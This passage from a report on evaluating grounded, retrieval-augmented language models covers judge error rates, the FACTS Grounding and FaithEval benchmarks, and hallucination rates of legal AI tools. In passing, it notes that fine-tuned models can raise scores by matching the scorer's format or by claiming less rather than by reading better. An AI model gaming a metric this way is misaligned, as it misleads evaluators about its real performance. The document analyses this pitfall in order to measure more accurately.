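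Fine-tuning makes scoring errors likely because it teaches a model to write in the expected form. If the scorer accepts "47 Nm" but not "47 newton metres", the trained model may score higher without reading the documents any better. Much the same problem arose with RAFT's untrained baseline on HotpotQA. The team should ask the trained and untrained models for the same format and have someone read a sample of responses from each, including some that the scorer rejected.

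#### How often model judges are wrong

A language model can read free text more flexibly than a script, but it makes its own mistakes, and not only because its own knowledge biases it. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared possible judges for FACTS Grounding with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published rates imply that the human raters accepted 252 responses and rejected 68, and that the two judges they chose did as follows:

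| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses rejected | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 75.9% |
| Accepting everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 78.8% |

Accepting every response would have matched the humans' verdicts more often than either judge did, but it would have been useless for identifying bad responses. The researchers therefore chose the judges by a measure that gives equal weight to the responses humans accepted and the ones they rejected.

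If these error rates held for every model, a model whose responses were all supported would score only about 78% on average with these two judges. The error rates probably vary with the writing style and the documents, so 78% is only a rough upper limit. Still, a score of 74% does not mean that a quarter of the responses contained fabrications.

Judges tend to agree more on which system is better than on how good it is. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) used two models to judge descriptions generated from structured facts. Human raters found 14 unfaithful descriptions from one system. Both judges identified 11 of them, but one judge flagged 14 descriptions in total and the other 21. If a team switches judges between two tests, the results could easily differ a lot even when the model is the same.

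Published gains can also disappear when one judge scores every method. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compared five training methods with the same base model, settings, judge and claim checker. Apart from two results on long answers, none did significantly better than the untrained model, and two methods lost about 25 and 18 points on TruthfulQA. At least one of the exceptions came from a model that wrote very brief answers.

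An easy check is to have the judge score the same response several times. Chen, Parker and colleagues did this before using judges in training, and rejected setups in which repeated scores for one response varied so much that they hid the differences between responses. The check finds random errors but not consistent bias, so the pump maker also needs an engineer to grade about a hundred responses without knowing which model wrote them.

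### What the public tests cover

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 examples, about half of them private. Each contains a request written by a person and a document of up to 32,000 tokens from a field such as law, medicine or finance. A response is judged on whether the document supports every claim and, separately, on whether it addresses the request. The latter check stops a model from scoring well with a vague answer like "Wind energy is clean, but it has some challenges too."

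*AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reported the newest top score, with GPT-5.2 in first place at 76.17% on March 25, 2026. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. The second version of the test replaced the judges and changed their instructions, so the lower score isn't evidence of a decline.

The requests in FACTS Grounding can be answered from the supplied document, so it tests only the condition in which the model receives the gold passage alone, and not how the model responds when a search fails. FaithEval covers more of the other conditions. According to *aiXamine* (2025), it has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts in three groups. In the first, the context lacks the necessary detail and the right response is "unknown". For example, one question asks whether more people drove alone or shared cars in 2009, but the context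 gives the figure for shared cars only for 2015. In the second group, documents contradict each other and the model should report the conflict. In the third, the context contains false statements that the model should follow, as in the pump maker's fourth condition.

The second group has become too easy to distinguish between strong models. In August 2026, Chen, Parker and colleagues reported that six models scored between 96.7% and 99.3%. GPT-5.2 did much worse on Sun and colleagues' test, which required it to present both answers. Presenting both is harder than noticing a conflict and closer to what a technician needs.

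RAGTruth (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is mainly useful for testing and training programs that detect fabrications, so a score on it measures the detector rather than the model that answers questions. It contains nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote from supplied material, covering question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data. Human annotators marked the words that contradicted the material or had no basis in it. The pump maker could use RAGTruth to choose a detector before trying it on its own manuals.

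These tests are mainly useful for checking whether fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents has damaged the model's ability to read others. They do not replace the five conditions, because they use different questions for different situations and contain no pump manuals.

### Testing the whole system

Technicians will use the search system and the model together, and testing them together can give much worse results than a vendor's description suggests. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools that search documents and answer with citations. They asked each tool more than 200 questions and graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said.

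Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of their responses, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4, a general model without the legal search, in 43%. Lexis+ AI was more reliable than Ask Practical Law AI despite their similar hallucination rates. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses, including refusals, to more than 60%. Over two fifths of Ask Practical Law AI's remaining responses were hallucinated.

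Lawyers can use these results to judge how much checking the tools needed at the time. The results can't show whether fine-tuning helped or hurt, because a wrong answer might come from a search that missed a later ruling, a passage cut off at the wrong place, or a model that misread a good source. The tools also differ from GPT-4 in their search and prompts, and possibly in the model itself. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same system that differ only in the model's weights.

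Thomson Reuters, which makes two of those tools, came closer to this in its 2026 tests of the Thomson models. Chen, Parker and colleagues ran every model in the same research system, which plans searches, retrieves sources and writes a long report. They started from openly available Qwen models and trained them in several stages, so the comparison reflects the effects of much more than fine-tuning on grounded answers. The table shows the scores before and after training.

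| Test and model size | Claims supported, before | After | Completeness, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, large | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Tax, large | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Journalism, large | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Legal, small | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Tax, small | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Journalism, small | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The large model's reports became more complete, but the share of their claims that were supported fell slightly in all three fields. That share rose in all three fields for the small model. The legal and tax tests had only about 50 questions each, so the differences of two or three points may be due to chance. These are also the developer's own tests, with a language model as the judge.

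The legal score of 0.83 is not comparable to the 17% of hallucinated responses from 2025, because the score is an average over claims and the 17% counts whole responses. A model with a score of 0.83 could have an unsupported claim in nearly every report.

Even with the same research system, the two versions of a model did not necessarily read the same sources, because each chose its own searches. A model can improve its support score by finding better documents, reading them more carefully, or claiming less. To separate these effects, the pump maker can save the pages its search returns for a few hundred real questions and give the same pages to both the original and the trained model. It should then run both models with live search. If the trained model does better on the saved pages but not in live use, its reading has improved and the remaining problem is probably in the search.
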